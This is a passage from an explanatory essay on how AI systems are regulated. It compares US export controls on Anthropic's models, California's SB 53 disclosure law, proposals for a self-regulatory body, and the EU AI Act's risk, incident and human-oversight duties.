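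The system has been less voluntary in practice. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for weeks. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but argues that this was worse, because nobody outside knew what standard the models had failed or how to appeal. The FDA at least has to give reasons, and SEDASYS reached the market after its maker appealed.

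California has gone further than the federal government on disclosure. Its 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release and tell the state about serious incidents. The law does not require the state's approval. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

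Congress has several alternatives to an FDA for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose imminent, catastrophic risks. Neither approach would stop a company from giving an AI agent a task that could seriously harm one person at a time, the kind of harm that device approval mostly addresses.

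In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The high-risk rules will add requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and will apply according to what a system is used for. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company that adapts someone else's AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's obligations. An employer that adapts a general agent to recruit staff would therefore be responsible for its design under Article 14. However, for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the company will check its own compliance, and no regulator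 or notified body will have to approve the agent before it is used.
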